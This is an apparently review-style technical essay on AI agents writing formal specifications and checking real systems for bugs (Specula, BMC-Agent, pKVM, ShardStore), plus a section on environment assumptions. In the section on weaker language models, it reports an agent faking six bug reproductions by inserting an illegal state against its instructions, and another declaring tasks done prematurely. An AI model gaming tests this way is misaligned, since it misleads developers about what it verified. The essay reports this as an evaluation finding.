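| Overfitted | Replaces everything after entry 1 | 1, 2 |
| Correct | Finds that entry 2 already matches and changes nothing | 1, 2, 3 |

Both rules produce the same log when messages arrive in order, so runs of that kind can't distinguish them. TLC also explores runs where delayed messages arrive out of order, and it found that the overfitted rule could delete a committed entry. This violated State Machine Safety, the invariant that any two servers agree on every entry that both treat as committed.

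Trace validation and model checking constrain each other because they detect opposite mistakes:

| Mistake in the model | Which check can detect it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| It forbids a step that the code takes | Trace validation | A recorded run with that step |
| It allows a step that the code never takes | Model checking | An invariant that the step leads the model to violate |

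If an agent loosens a rule to fit the recorded runs, the model may violate an invariant, and tightening the rule to satisfy the invariant may make the model reject a recorded run. But each check depends on the condition in the last column. If no recorded run includes a crash, a model without `crash` can pass both checks.

### Deciding what is wrong when an invariant fails

When TLC reports a violation, the model may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the invariant may be too strict. Cheng and colleagues report that agents usually recognise a bad invariant if they have to cite evidence against it. The hardest case came from SONiC, an operating system for network switches. The agent had assumed that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as when one gateway hands over to the other, and the agent needed four revisions to get the invariant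 right.

Agents find it harder to tell a faulty model from a bug in the code. Cheng and colleagues argue that later steps expose both possible misjudgments:

- If the agent mistakes a faulty model for a bug, it will fail to reproduce the bug.
- If it mistakes a bug for a faulty model, it will tighten the model to exclude the bad state, and trace validation will then reject the model.

The second argument is weaker than the first, because trace validation rejects the tighter model only if a recorded run contains a step that the model now forbids. A bug that depends on a rare order of events may not occur in any recorded run. The guard that hides RWW in the job queue, which allows `expire` only when nobody is working, would pass both checks if every expiry in the recorded runs followed a crash. Specula is therefore better at preventing false alarms than at preventing missed bugs.

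To reproduce a violation, the agent follows the steps of TLC's counterexample in the real system. It starts with ordinary client requests. If those aren't enough, it adds delays between requests, then sets up conditions such as a value left behind by a crash, and finally adds delays inside the system's own code. Specula's instructions forbid it to insert an illegal state, call private functions or change the system's logic.

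The agent reproduced 47.5% of the violations that reached this stage, confirming that they were real bugs. It dismissed another 48.8% with evidence from the system and used what it learned to correct the model or the invariant. About half of the violations were false alarms even though the models had passed trace validation, so a team that skipped reproduction would have to separate them from the real bugs by hand.

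Cheng and colleagues say that Specula reports no false positives, on the grounds that it reproduced every bug. Reproduction shows that the code can behave in a certain way, but whether that behaviour is wrong still depends on the invariant. Their claim is therefore narrower than saying that the developers agreed with every report.

### Cases missing from SONiC

Specula checked five modules of SONiC and found at least one bug in each. Three of these bugs are missing cases in the code itself:

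| Module | Situation without a proper response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Link manager | One start-up case in the logic for switching to a backup | The link gets stuck and can't recover |
| High-availability manager | Removal of a group of components | Other components continue to rely on the group |
| Switch coordination | A request to synchronise again after the first handshake | Two switches stop coordinating |

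In the coordination module, a handshake between two switches moves the connection through a series of numbered states. The last of these is EXCHANGE, the normal working state, and the next number is ERROR. After a switch sends its data to its partner, the code adds one to the state number. This is correct during the handshake, but the partner can also request the data again later. The code then moves from EXCHANGE to ERROR, and the switches can't coordinate until the connection resets. The repair is a guard:

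```
if (MLACP(csm).current_state < EXCHANGE)
    MLACP(csm).current_state++;
```

A faithful model of the old code also lacks this guard, so it would pass trace validation. The fault shows up when the model is checked against the invariant that a request to synchronise must not change the protocol's state once the handshake is over.

The high-availability manager notified every dependent component when it set up a group, but none when it removed one. The agent's invariant requires removal to notify every component that setup notified. Comparing an operation with its opposite in this way can expose a missing case even when the case is undocumented. SONiC's own tests could not have found this bug because none of them removes a group. They missed the coordination bug because it occurs only with a particular order of messages.

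In all, Specula found 25 bugs in SONiC, 19 of them new. The developers had confirmed one by the time of the paper.

### A deadlock in libgomp

The GCC compiler's library for parallel programs, libgomp, makes threads wait for one another at a barrier. A thread with nothing to do there goes to sleep. When something wakes it, it checks a flag that indicates whether any tasks are pending. Specula found this sequence:

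1. Every thread at the barrier is asleep, but one task is still waiting for a signal from outside.
2. An outside thread completes the task and wakes one of the sleeping threads.
3. The code for this kind of wake-up doesn't set the flag, so the woken thread finds no work and goes back to sleep.
4. No thread is left to finish the barrier, and the program hangs.

The code has two ways to wake a thread at the barrier, and only one of them set the flag. Yeung (2021), an earlier change to the same part of the library in *openmp*, had prevented a similar hang by setting the flag when a completed task makes new tasks ready to run. The deadlock that Specula found seems to be a related case, in which there is unfinished work but no new task. The bug had been in the library for about five years.

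Ordinary tests rarely produce this sequence because the outside thread has to finish at just the right moment. The agent reproduced it reliably by adding a delay to that thread.

Specula found the deadlock while checking a patch that adds a faster barrier to the library. The library's developers had asked for help with the patch, and the Specula team directed the agent to it. The agent also found a bug in the patch itself. When the barrier moved to its next round, it could lose a request to cancel the work, so some threads stopped while others continued. The run took about six hours of computing, and people spent another hour and a half reviewing the results. The patch's developer confirmed both bugs.

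### Results from 48 systems

Specula found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, of which 207 were new and 42 were known but not yet fixed. The team had reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Four projects (Autobahn, libspdm, spdm-rs and RabbitMQ's Raft library) account for 46 of the 68 confirmations. Developers had confirmed none of the 15 bugs in MongoDB.

Model checking found 200 of the 249 bugs, and the agent found the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. TLC's breadth-first search found 187 of the 200, and random simulation found the other 13. The counterexamples had a median length of 9 steps, and only about a tenth had more than 18. These lengths cover only the bugs that TLC reached within its time limit, so they don't show how many bugs with longer counterexamples remain. The data-loss bug that engineers found in DynamoDB needed 35 steps.

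For comparison, Cheng and colleagues ran Claude Code without Specula on five of the systems, once alone and once with standard TLA+ tools. They measured the specifications' quality with SysMoBench, using properties they wrote themselves. They also tried Specula with two weaker language models.

| Method | Language model | Agreement with recorded runs | Supplied properties satisfied | Bugs found |
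|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | Opus 4.8 | 70% | 84% | 2 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Opus 4.8 | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula | Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula | Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% | 0 |

The number of bugs found varies far more than agreement with recorded runs. With Sonnet, Specula scored 90% on agreement but found only a sixth as many bugs as it did with Opus. A specification can match nearly everything in the recorded runs and still help little in finding bugs, perhaps because the bugs involve behaviour that those runs don't contain.

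Full agreement in a comparison doesn't rule out differences. SIGOPS explains that some comparisons represent a log only by its length and the term of its last entry, where a term is a numbered period with at most one leader. Such comparisons can't detect a wrong entry in the middle of the log.

Cheng and colleagues attribute Specula's advantage to more relevant detail in the models, its use of scenarios, and a larger number of invariants. They did not test Specula with any of these removed, so we don't know how much each contributed. Specula also did much more work and cost 4.8 to 37 times as much per system as Claude Code alone. A fairer test would give Claude Code the same budget, for instance by running it many times.

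The reported median cost of checking a system is $57, with a maximum of $168, and the median time is 3.69 hours. These figures probably cover only one part of a larger system. In the comparison, Specula checked 19 modules from the five systems at an average of $50.73 each, which is about $960 in total and more than $190 per system. Even so, this is cheap compared with the months that experts have spent writing similar specifications by hand.

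### Weaker language models

Using a cheaper language model can raise the cost of finding each bug. With Sonnet, Specula spent 61% as much as with Opus but found far fewer bugs, so each bug cost about $59 instead of $16. With Haiku, it spent a seventeenth as much but often declared the task finished too early and found no bugs. On the project's web page, Cheng and colleagues warn that lower reasoning settings noticeably reduce the number of bugs found.

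These results make a run that finds no bugs hard to interpret. With Sonnet, Specula found none in MongoDB or in sofa-jraft, a Java version of Raft, although it had found bugs in both with Opus. A user who had only the Sonnet results might have concluded that the two systems were sound. Opus 4.8 may also have missed bugs that the stronger models Anthropic has since released could find.

Sonnet also faked some reproductions. In its runs, 39 false bug reports reached the reproduction stage. The agent followed the instructions for 33 of them, withdrawing each one after failing to reproduce it. For the other six, it inserted an illegal state directly into the running system so that the test appeared to succeed. The team saw no such violations with Opus. Specula's instructions already forbid this shortcut, so anyone using a weaker model should also inspect how each test creates the failure.

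### What Specula can miss

The number of bugs Specula found doesn't show how many it missed. It found 42 bugs that were already known, but the paper doesn't report how many known bugs the systems had in total, so readers can't estimate what share Specula finds. Cheng and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the agents model everything or capture every property a system should have.

Specula is probably weak at checking liveness, because 99.1% of the invariants were safety properties. It mostly relies on TLC's deadlock check to find systems that stop making progress. That check can detect a hang like the one in libgomp, where no further step is possible, but not a system that keeps taking steps without making progress.

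Tests of HashiCorp Raft, one of the 48 systems, provide an example. As Lim, in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, reports, the testing company Antithesis ran three servers in a simulator that disrupts the network between them, and found three bugs:

- A race between two threads can make servers store different commands at the same position in the log.
- If a leader starts to hand over its role and then loses it for another reason, a flag may stay set. If that server becomes leader again later, it refuses all client requests.
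- A follower with outdated log entries rejects the leader's updates, so the leader sends it a complete copy of the data. The follower keeps the outdated entries, rejects the next update, and the cycle repeats forever.

A deadlock check wouldn't report the second and third cases, because the servers can still take steps in both. A liveness property could catch them, and so could an invariant requiring that no newly elected leader has the flag set.

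Cheng and colleagues also count three bugs in HashiCorp Raft, but describe only one, in which a leader with a stalled disk keeps sending heartbeats and so prevents the other servers from electing a replacement. Lim also describes three bugs, but not this one. Specula's other two bugs can match at most two of Lim's, so Specula's count leaves out at least one of Lim's, provided both teams tested the same version and counted bugs in the same way. Antithesis did not report the stalled-disk bug from its tests, so neither method found every bug. Antithesis sells this kind of testing, but its bug reports are public.

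The race between threads resembles the earlier example of `claim`, in which the code takes two steps and the specification only one. Suppose server A has been elected leader for term 5 and server B for term 6, but A hasn't heard about B:

1. A client sends a command to A, which prepares to add it to the log.
2. Before A labels the entry with a term, a heartbeat from B arrives on another thread and changes A's current term to 6.
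3. A labels the entry with term 6 and sends it to the other servers, although A isn't the leader for that term.
4. B adds a different command at the same position, also labelled with term 6.

The servers treat the two entries as the same because their positions and terms match, so different servers may carry out different commands. In the published TLA+ specification of Raft, a server finishes handling one message before it starts on the next, so this sequence cannot occur. Specula can avoid this omission only if the agent notices that the code handles heartbeats on a separate thread and splits the step accordingly.

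### Use since July

Independent evidence about Specula is still scarce. Cheng and colleagues report that several companies have used it, but their paper doesn't name the companies or describe their results. In November 2026, *TLAPS-Bench* reused Specula's specifications of etcd's Raft code, HashiCorp Raft and LLVM's libomp, a parallel-programming library. Six of the benchmark's authors had also worked on Specula, so this was not an independent test.

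It does check the specifications more strictly, since agents had to prove each property or find a counterexample. The best model proved three of eight properties for etcd and one of six for HashiCorp Raft. Cheng and colleagues warn that specifications in the benchmark may be wrong even though most have been heavily model checked. They found 46 problems while preparing the 95 specifications, only three of which came from Specula. One was in a MongoDB specification, which allowed a transaction that went through two routers to read data as of two different times. Model checking had missed this because it was run with only one router.

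The HashiCorp results also suggest that Specula's specification lacks the race between threads. According to Lim, this race can make the real code violate four of the specification's six properties. The agents had TLC to search for counterexamples in the specification, but none has found one for any of the four. No agent has proved any of the four either, so the race may be in the specification but too hard to reach. If an agent proves one of them, and the specification describes the version that Antithesis tested, the proof will show that the specification is missing a case.

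## Checking the code an agent writes, piece by piece

The race in HashiCorp Raft occurs within a few lines of code that a model of the whole system can easily leave out. Engineers can also check the code itself, one component or function at a time. Lightweight formal methods are partial, automated checks of this kind. Engineers keep them beside the code and run them after each change, like ordinary tests.

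These checks don't examine the system as a whole. Each worker's code in the job queue may be correct on its own, so checking the workers separately wouldn't reveal that both can have the same job. Many of the checks also try only a sample of the possible inputs, or stop at some bound. Their advantage is that nobody has to keep a separate model consistent with the code.

### Checking a single function

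An executable reference model is a simple program that has the same interface as the real component and gives the right answers, but lacks the real one's speed and durability. Suppose the job queue stores its jobs on disk and keeps recent ones in a memory cache. The reference model can be a plain table of jobs and statuses. A test applies the same operations to both and compares the answers. If `cancel` removes a job from the disk but not from the cache, the real queue still lists the job, the model doesn't, and the test fails. But if neither the queue nor the model handles the case where a worker is already running the job, the two will probably agree and the test will pass.

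In property-based testing, the test's author states a property and a program tries many random inputs, looking for one that violates it. For example, the earlier table of retry rules could be written as a function `next_action(attempts, age)` that returns nothing after a third failure within the first hour. The property to test is that the function always returns an action. If the program picks `attempts` from 1 to 5 and `age` from 0 to 120 whole minutes, the function returns nothing for about a tenth of the inputs, so a hundred tests will almost certainly find the gap. If the gap existed only at minute 60, it would be one input in 605, and a hundred tests would miss it about 85% of the time. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads the code and documentation of Python modules, infers such properties, then writes and runs the tests.

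Bounded model checking translates the function into a formula and uses a solver to look for any input that violates the property, so it would find the single bad minute too. The check is bounded because the tool follows each loop for only a fixed number of rounds. If a loop over failed jobs goes wrong only at the tenth job, a check of five rounds won't find the fault. Setting up these tools takes some expertise. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz (2026) equip agents such as Claude Code to choose and run one.

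### Amazon's storage node

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes such checks on ShardStore, the program that stores customers' data on disks in Amazon S3. Engineers frequently change its code, which is more than 40,000 lines of Rust. The reference models are simpler and total 450 lines. For example, the real index is a complicated tree spread over the disk, while its model is a hash table.

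The tests apply random sequences of reads, writes, reboots and background tasks to both the code and the model, and compare the results. One background task, which recovers disk space from deleted data, does nothing in the model because it should never change what a customer can read. The team ran tens of millions of sequences before every deployment.

Crashes and concurrency needed separate checks. A crash may legitimately lose recent writes, so ShardStore returns an object with each write that shows whether the data has safely reached the disk. After a simulated crash, the test requires only the safe writes to be readable. For concurrency, the tool Loom tries every order of steps in small pieces of code, and Shuttle tries random orders in tests too large for Loom. The team had no effective way to check crashes and concurrency together, so these checks could miss a fault that occurs only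 when the two combine.

The checks kept 16 issues out of production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving concurrency. This count excludes bugs that developers caught on their own machines before submitting the code. In one of the 16, a background task wrote a new piece of the index to disk and then recorded its location. If the space-recovery task ran between those two steps, it found no reference to the new piece and discarded it, losing recent entries.

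Two of the 16 issues were mistakes in the reference models. A random sequence of 61 operations with nine crashes exposed one of these mistakes, and the testing tool automatically cut the sequence down to six operations with one crash. A short failing example helps because a person still has to work out whether the code or the model is wrong.

The checks missed at least one bug that they should have caught. A developer had added a cache, and every test made it so large that the code rarely read data from outside it. A later change broke the code that handles those reads. A reviewer noticed the bug by reading the code, and the tests also exposed it once the team shrank the cache. The team now measures which parts of the code the tests reach. It doesn't use these tests to check what happens when the disk runs out of space, because they can't distinguish a disk that is properly full from one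 filled by a space leak in the code.

Two formal-methods experts spent nine months on the models and tests, and a third spent three months. ShardStore's engineers, none of whom had experience with formal methods, then took over most of the work. By the time of the paper, they had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the test code. The experts first wrote the models in specialised modelling languages such as Alloy, but switched to Rust when they discussed who would maintain them. The engineers also use the models in place of real components in unit tests, so adding a feature often forces them to update the model. This keeps the models current, but the same people may write the code and its model, and forget the same case in both.

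### Contracts that an agent infers

An agent that checks unfamiliar code has to work out what each component is for from the code itself, whereas Amazon's experts could ask ShardStore's engineers. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, which does this one function at a time. A language model reads a function and some of the places that call it, then proposes a contract with a precondition callers must meet and a postcondition they can rely on. A bounded model checker for C or Rust then checks whether the function satisfies the contract within the chosen bounds.

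Their example is `read_u32`, which reads four bytes from a given address without checking that four bytes are there:

1. The agent proposes the precondition that the address is not null.
2. The checker returns a counterexample in which fewer than four readable bytes follow the address, so the function reads past the end.
3. The tool examines the callers and finds that none of them can supply such an address, because they check the length first.
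4. The agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes.
5. The checker passes the function. Each caller now has to meet the new precondition when the tool checks it.

The function still doesn't handle a short input, but that limit is now written in the contract. `read_u32` is public, so a program outside the project could call it with two bytes. Sun and colleagues say that whether this is a security defect depends on what the interface is meant to guarantee and whether anyone can reach the faulty call.

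Most of the difficulty is in sorting counterexamples. BMC-Agent repeats each one with the real code of the called functions, traces the inputs back through the callers, and tries to trigger the fault in a compiled program. Finally, an agent judges whether the situation could arise in the deployed system, and uses that judgment to decide which contracts to repair. In a test on 47 functions, removing the judgment step cut confirmed bugs from 11 to one.

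The main comparison used VibeOS, a 15,000-line operating system in C that a language model helped write. The other tool, FM-Agent, also infers contracts but checks them with a language model's reasoning instead of a solver.

| Tool | Reports | Confirmed bugs | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Agent | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| BMC-Agent | 43 | 21 | 49% |

Reviewers rejected about half of BMC-Agent's reports, although they were strict and also excluded reports that needed extra assumptions about the environment. Checking 600 functions cost an estimated $90. The two tools found different kinds of bug. Six of FM-Agent's bugs were functions that broke their documented contract or did things in the wrong order, such as one that reported success after sound playback had failed partway. BMC-Agent confirmed none of these. The bugs it did find were arithmetic errors, bad memory accesses and an unchecked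 packet length, which a solver can detect without a description of the function's purpose.

On standard benchmarks with known answers, BMC-Agent raised no false alarms on 20 safe programs when it used the checker CBMC, and two false alarms when it used ESBMC. In 29 Linux driver tasks that each contained a reachable fault, it found 18 of the faults with CBMC, while CBMC alone found 10.

The results on real Linux drivers are more relevant to missing cases. The team proposed 42 fixes, and Linux maintainers had merged 14 of them by November 23, 2026. At least ten of the 14 concern what a driver does after an operation fails. For example, several drivers switched off a device's clock even though the device had failed to suspend. Through its own review, the team also confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects, including seven in a C compiler that Claude largely wrote.

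### How a contract can hide a missing case

A checker stops reporting a counterexample once a precondition excludes it, even if the situation can occur. Suppose the agent sees that the caller of `next_action` always waits at least 45 minutes between tries, and adds a precondition that a third failure never comes within the first hour. The function then passes the check. But if an operator can retry immediately, for example from a separate program, the precondition hides a real gap, just as the same assumption does in the domain constraint D.

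BMC-Agent guards against this by using a solver to test whether any caller it has observed could violate a tighter precondition before accepting it. On VibeOS, the tool rejected 95 tightenings in 611 rounds of refinement. In the example, this check would catch an operator's button if it were in the same code, but not if it were in a program the tool never sees. A "clean" verdict therefore depends on the inferred contract as well as the bound. Someone looking for missing cases could start with the preconditions the agent added after a counterexample, since each one records a situation that the function doesn't handle.

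### An agent's specification of a hypervisor

The method used for ShardStore also works on much lower-level code. pKVM, Google's hypervisor for Android, keeps virtual machines and the Android kernel out of each other's memory. In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025) wrote a specification of pKVM in C, the language pKVM itself is written in. Before and after each call to the hypervisor, their code converts the real memory tables into a simple map of who may access which page. A specification function uses the map from before the call to compute what the map should be afterward, and the test compares this with the actual map. If a call gives a page to a virtual machine but leaves the kernel with access to it, the expected and actual maps differ. The team found several critical bugs this way.

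Katsura, Memarian and Sewell (2026), in *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, had an agent based on OpenAI's Codex write and refine such specifications for a recent version of pKVM. The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs. Some broke the rules about who owns a page, and some could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's own. Every bug that the agent called serious was real. The experiment took less than a month of human work and a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

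The four bugs were found while the agent was writing and refining the specifications. Writing a specification can expose a bug before any test runs, because the agent has to decide what each call should do and may notice that the code does something else. Running a test can then expose other bugs when the maps differ. The four bugs are therefore evidence for writing specifications and testing against them together, not for the run-time comparison alone. Experts had also made the agent's task much easier by working out how to represent pKVM's state and compare it safely while several processors were running.

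### When the code is the specification

An agent that can write specifications in an ordinary programming language might also derive them from the code. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, tested this on payment software that has to keep his restaurant's cash register, card terminal and payment company, Finix, in agreement. Claude models had written the code. Seven language models read it and wrote its rules in three forms: a plain JavaScript function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, a program for SAM (a JavaScript design pattern that Dubray invented), and TLA+. The table shows the percentage of 101 recorded steps reproduced by the specifications of four of the models.

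| Model | Plain function | SAM | TLA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 88.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8 | 0 | 79.6 |
| Mistral Large | 97.0 | 79.6 | 34.5 |

The plain function was best or tied for every model. Haiku scored zero with SAM because it declared actions the way the restaurant's code does, which the library doesn't accept, so nothing ran. The Claude models lost points in TLA+ mostly because the scoring needs a next state even when the software ignores an action, while a TLA+ guard normally allows no step in that case. A companion study, *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), also found on SysMoBench that the required form mattered more than the language. Dubray concludes only that current models write the plain function most reliably, and leaves open whether code is a good language for specifications.

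A perfect score means that the specification does what the code does, and the code had seven gaps in its handling of failures. In the most serious one, a cashier cancels a sale while the payment request is still on its way to Finix. There is nothing to cancel yet, so the register marks the sale as cancelled. The request then arrives, and the customer can still tap a card and pay. The register ignores the late notice that a payment exists, and a specification that matches the code does the same.

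Dubray patched the code to address these gaps. Fable 5 and another Claude model wrote new specifications from the patched code, and these reproduced all 99 steps recorded from it. A specification that matched the old code perfectly failed six of those steps. Each specification matched the version it described, so comparing specifications with the code couldn't establish which version handled payments correctly.

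The audit found the gaps by modeling what the code lacked, the same approach as adding `crash` to the job queue. Claude agents wrote a TLA+ model that included Finix, the network, the customer and the staff, and let things go wrong one at a time. The properties came from the code's comments and mechanisms, which imply, for instance, that the register must record every successful charge or be able to recover it. TLC found counterexamples of six to nine steps for five of the seven gaps. The evidence comes from a single system, and Claude models wrote the code, the audit and the patch, so an independent replication would be valuable.

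Existing test code makes an incomplete specification for a similar reason. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a pipeline that uses fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed random inputs to a library, as the specification. The pipeline produced machine-checked proofs and found hundreds of bugs across 239 entry points in 123 libraries, but nobody wrote those harnesses to state what a library should do. *Pre-QED* proposes that agents write harnesses to serve as specifications. One agent would use code coverage to find what a harness leaves out, and another would state the order in which a program must call the library's functions.

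Some rules are in neither the code nor its tests. An early version of Dubray's patch refunded customers automatically. Dubray then explained that the register can't restrict refunds to particular employees, so every employee would have been able to issue them. The patch now leaves refunds to a person with access to Finix's website.

A second program can also share the code's mistake. The recorded steps came from runs against an emulator, a program in the same repository that imitates Finix. When the register sends the same payment request twice, Finix rejects the second and returns the number of the first payment. The code looked for that number in a field called `transfer`, and the emulator put it there. A test that sent the same request twice to Finix's test server showed that Finix puts it somewhere else. The code for recovering from a duplicate request had worked in every run against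 the emulator, but it couldn't work with the version of Finix's interface that the restaurant uses.

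## Whether the model covers the real world

Like Dubray's emulator, a specification depends on assumptions about the world outside the system, including people and other systems. These are called environment assumptions. If one is false, the software can satisfy the specification and people can still get the wrong result.

### What a specification needs from the world

In 1997 two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, published a scheme that separates what the software does from what its customers want. It has three parts, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines for students in roughly these terms:

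- **R**, the requirement, is what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- **W**, the environment assumptions, is what holds in the world regardless of the software.
- **S**, the specification, is what the software must do at the points where it touches the world.

The three should fit together like this:

```
W, S ⊢ R
```

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S with no further knowledge of the world. Zave later wrote that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

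*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the software can't observe the car's position. It can only switch the motor on or off and read a sensor at each floor. Two facts about the lift relate the motor and sensor to the car's position. The sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, a rising car stops 0.25 inches below the floor.

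Suppose the lift wears until the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops. The car then halts 3.75 inches above the floor, where a passenger could trip. The software meets S, so comparing the code with S would not reveal the problem, and neither would checking a model that still uses 8 inches.

Jackson adds that W has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, which can be hard to predict because people change their habits in response to a new system. An assumption that is true when an engineer writes it can therefore become false later.

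### The landing in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

An A320 slows down on the runway using wheel brakes, ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and thrust reversers (which redirect the engines' thrust forwards). The spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's computers use sensors to infer whether it has landed.

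| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs are compressed, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 0.8 times a reference speed |

It takes a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress each shock absorber. (For the wheel brakes, the commission's narrative of the accident gives 72 knots instead of the reference speed.)

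For the reversers, R is that they open when the pilots select them on the ground, and never in the air. S is that they open when the pilots have selected them and both shock absorbers are compressed. To get from S to R, W has to include the assumption that both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the ground, and at no other time. In Warsaw the first half of that assumption was false for nine seconds:

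| Time | Event | Distance along the runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main leg registers contact | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 15:33:52 | Pilots have selected full reverse | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 15:33:57 | Left main leg registers contact | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
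| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

Several things kept the left shock absorber from compressing. Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual, and at that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The pilots also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, which brought the right leg down first. They felt the contact and believed both legs were on the runway.

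The other condition for the spoilers did not help, because it also required the wheels on both sides to be turning. The wheel brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left leg registered contact. The tyres had probably been sliding on the water since touchdown, which may explain the delay.

The aircraft covered 755 metres in those nine seconds, and the commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. Comparing the two figures overstates the effect of the delay, because earlier braking would have started from a higher speed.

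The commission found no fault in the aircraft's condition and blamed the accident on the crew's decisions. The tailwind was well above the limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also listed the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual as contributing factors. The accident is a clear example of S holding while R failed, but the false assumption was only one of its causes.

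Loosening the conditions would create other risks. The commission recommended only that Airbus study an emergency override. Airbus describes another A320 landing in which the reversers began to open, as designed, once both main legs had compressed. The crew then decided to take off again, and one reverser stayed open until the end of the flight. The sensors had correctly detected that the aircraft was on the ground, but S also depended on it staying there. Airbus relies on pilots following procedures to keep that assumption true, and has added technical safeguards.

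### Defining the ground by its sensors

Whether a model checker could find the Warsaw problem depends on how the author represents being on the ground. One way is to define it by the sensors:

```
OnGround == leftCompressed /\ rightCompressed
```

The property "if the pilots select reverse on the ground, the reversers open" then passes, because it only repeats the rule for the reversers. The other way is to make `onGround` a variable that can change independently of the sensors. TLC would then quickly find a state in which the aircraft is on the ground, the left shock absorber is not compressed, and the reversers stay shut.

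Jackson calls the first approach a definition and the second a designation, which ties a term to something people can observe. Suppose a warehouse system defines its expected stock as everything recorded coming in minus everything recorded going out. The actual stock is the number of items on the shelves. A model that contains only the expected stock can't represent a theft. Adding the actual stock lets the author write "actual stock always equals expected stock", so that somebody can ask whether it's true.

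Confusing a valve's control signal with its actual position contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. An indicator on the control panel showed the valve as shut when it was open. The indicator was based on whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve, and nobody had specified that "shut" had to refer to the valve itself.

### The argument from missing variables

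The difficulty applies to every check described so far that works on the model alone. The argument has three premises:

1. A checker explores only the states that the model's variables and events can express.
2. Choosing those variables and events is an assumption about the world, namely that nothing else affects whether the requirement holds.
3. Nothing computed from the model alone can reveal a variable that it lacks.

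It follows that a run without errors can't establish that the model is complete relative to the real world.

The third premise, that the model covers what matters in the real world, is the least obvious, and TLC's output can't show whether it holds. Suppose two companies use the same model of the job queue. At one company, a job resizes a picture, so doing it twice is harmless. At the other, a job charges a credit card. TLC gives both companies the same output because their files are identical, even though the model contains everything the first company needs and leaves out something vital to the second.

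A model sometimes contains a clue to what it is missing, such as a property about crashed workers in a model where no worker can crash. But that clue exists only because somebody thought of crashes when writing the property.

### A payment whose confirmation never arrives

Suppose a job in the queue charges a customer's card. To give the model every advantage, suppose also that the queue can somehow tell a crashed worker from a slow one, so `expire` applies only when nobody is working. TLC then confirms that at most one worker is ever working. But this can still happen:

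| What happens | State in the model | Times the card has been charged |
|---|---|---|
| A claims the job | RWI | 0 |
| The payment company charges the card | RWI | 1 |
| A crashes before the confirmation arrives | RCI | 1 |
| The time limit expires | QCI | 1 |
| B claims the job | RCW | 1 |
| The payment company charges the card again | RCW | 2 |
| B finishes the job | DCI | 2 |

The customer pays twice, yet TLC has visited every state in the middle column and found no violations. The two charges don't appear in the model, because they change none of its variables.

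Adding another rule would not help, because RCI stands for two situations. The worker may have crashed before the charge or after it, and another worker should try again only if the crash came before. A rule for RCI has to give the same response in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. No table that uses only these variables would be right, even if it had a rule for every reachable state.

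If the author adds a variable that counts charges and an event that increases it, TLC finds the double charge in six steps. One fix is to give each job an identifier that workers send with every payment request, so the payment company can refuse the second request, as Finix does.

This repair adds a new assumption to W, that the payment company recognises duplicates for as long as the queue may retry a job. If the company deletes identifiers after one day and the queue retries a job after two, the customer again pays twice. The model would need another variable, the age of the identifier, to express that. Jackson expects such exceptions to keep appearing, since any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of them.

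### Where the bugs in verified systems were

If the argument is right, systems with machine-checked proofs should fail mainly where they interact with something the proof leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. In each system, unverified code called the shim layer connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

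| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: communication | 5 | The server assumes that one read from the network returns a client's whole request |
| Shim layer: disk | 3 | The server treats a temporary failure to open a file as proof that the file does not exist |
| Shim layer: resource limits | 3 | Helping a server that has missed more than 500,000 requests crashes the leader |
| Specification | 2 | The specification doesn't require each request to take effect only once |
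| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can accept an incorrect program |

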